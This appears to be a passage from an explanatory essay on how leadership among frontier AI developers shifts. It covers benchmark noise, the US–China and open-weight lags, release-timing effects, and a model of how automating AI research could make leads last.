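Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, with a margin of error of several points for each. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would be longer if it required a statistically significant difference. Such measurement noise can change the ranking even when no lab's capability has changed.

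Leads between countries have lasted much longer. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Its mid-2026 scores suggest a similar lag. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

Models whose weights anyone can download are closer to the frontier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January, compared with three months in an October 2025 analysis. One extra month is weak evidence that closed models' lead is growing.

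The lead kept changing hands after Epoch AI's count ended. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on a different index.

First place would change often if erosion were stronger than feedback, but release dates can also cause frequent changes. Suppose that two companies progress at the same speed and one is always a month behind. Each releases a model every four months, and their releases alternate, two months apart. When the trailing company releases, its rival's best public model is two months old, so the trailing company takes first place. First place then changes every two months, although the same company is always ahead internally. A public ranking would not show that lead unless it exceeded two months.

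A steady lag is equally hard to interpret. In Gan's model, a follower may stay six months behind because it gets most of its progress by copying the leader, or because it does all its own research at the leader's speed. The two cases would look identical until the leader stopped. The follower that copied would then need about a year to catch up, while the one that did its own research would need six months, or less if its research was accelerating.

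The record also comes from a period when people still did much of the work of AI research. If AI takes over more of that work, λ₁ could rise from negative to positive, and past changes of leader would be weak evidence about the new rate. Even after feedback became stronger than erosion, two evenly matched developers could keep trading the lead for some time. If feedback were only 0.1 a year stronger than erosion, the developer ahead after the first year would still have a 36% chance of losing in the long run.
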